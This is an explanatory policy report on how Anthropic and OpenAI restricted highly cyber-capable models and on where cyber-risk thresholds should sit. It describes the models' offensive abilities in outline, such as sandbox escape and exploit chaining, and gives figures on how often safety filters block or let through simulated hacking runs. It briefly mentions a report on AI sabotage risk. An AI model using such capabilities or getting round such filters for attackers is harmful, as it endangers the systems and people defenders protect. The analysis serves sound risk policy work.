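### The reasons for restricting Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave access only to Project Glasswing's partners. It said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers' models to gain similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to repair important software first.

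The evidence of danger came from some of the world's best-maintained programs, but the reason for the restriction was timing. That reason fits the aggregate measure with an adaptation buffer, though the restriction did little for a water utility whose equipment can't take updates. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold, so the decision did not depend on one.

A marginal comparison would also have supported the restriction, because no publicly available model matched Mythos Preview at the time. That argument weakened as rivals caught up, while defenders still had many flaws to fix. Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

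OpenAI based its decision about Astra on tests against hardened targets. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. By September 1, it had decided that Astra met the threshold. In tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

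Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets failed. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's rating, because the threshold does not define "hardened," which can refer to the software alone or to everything that protects it. A hardened organization, unlike a hardened browser, also has monitoring and people ready to respond.

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then judged them sufficient. It planned to release the model more widely but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to help companies prevent attacks without empowering attackers, and that it also sees defensive security as an important source of revenue. The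 restriction could therefore also serve OpenAI's commercial interests.

OpenAI followed a similar approach in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. At first, only a small group of vetted customers had access.

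### Thresholds that flag too much or too late

A threshold based on weak targets would give early warning, but it might flag nearly every capable model. Even a simple script would pass a test that only required logging in to a controller with a factory password. Strict safeguards on every flagged model would also hinder defenders.

Anthropic's tests give an idea of how much safeguards can limit defenders. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated hacking challenges, five times each, with different levels of protection. Under the standard safeguards, the filters blocked all 50 runs at the first request. With the settings for approved defenders, they interrupted 46 runs and the other four succeeded. With the settings for professional teams that test security by simulating attacks, they blocked none and the model completed 34. A small organization that never applied for access would get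 the least help with this kind of testing.

Anthropic now varies the restrictions with the user's work as well as the model. Companies and public bodies, including operators of critical infrastructure, can apply for help defending their own systems. A much smaller group works under the fewest restrictions to test power grids, flight systems, telephone networks and payments between banks. Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government because a mistake could endanger lives or disrupt markets. This approach lets the company take special care with critical targets without declaring every model that could attack one too dangerous to release. It depends on Anthropic identifying who is using the model and what they are attacking, so it would not work for an open-weight model.

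Hardened-target thresholds avoid most false alarms and focus attention on abilities that few people already have, and on software whose failure could affect almost everyone. However, they trigger late. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and gave its first Critical rating in September. If open models lag by the four to seven months that AISI measured, attackers could download a model comparable to the first High one between June and September, about when the Critical threshold first took effect.

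The High level did require safeguards before then, so the gap was only partial. Developers can also act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was preparing for each new model as if it might reach High. Scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise applies some protections before a model reaches its thresholds, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

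Acting early requires judgment because tests rarely show exactly when a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. A developer could likewise assess weakly defended critical targets before any model can breach a hardened one.
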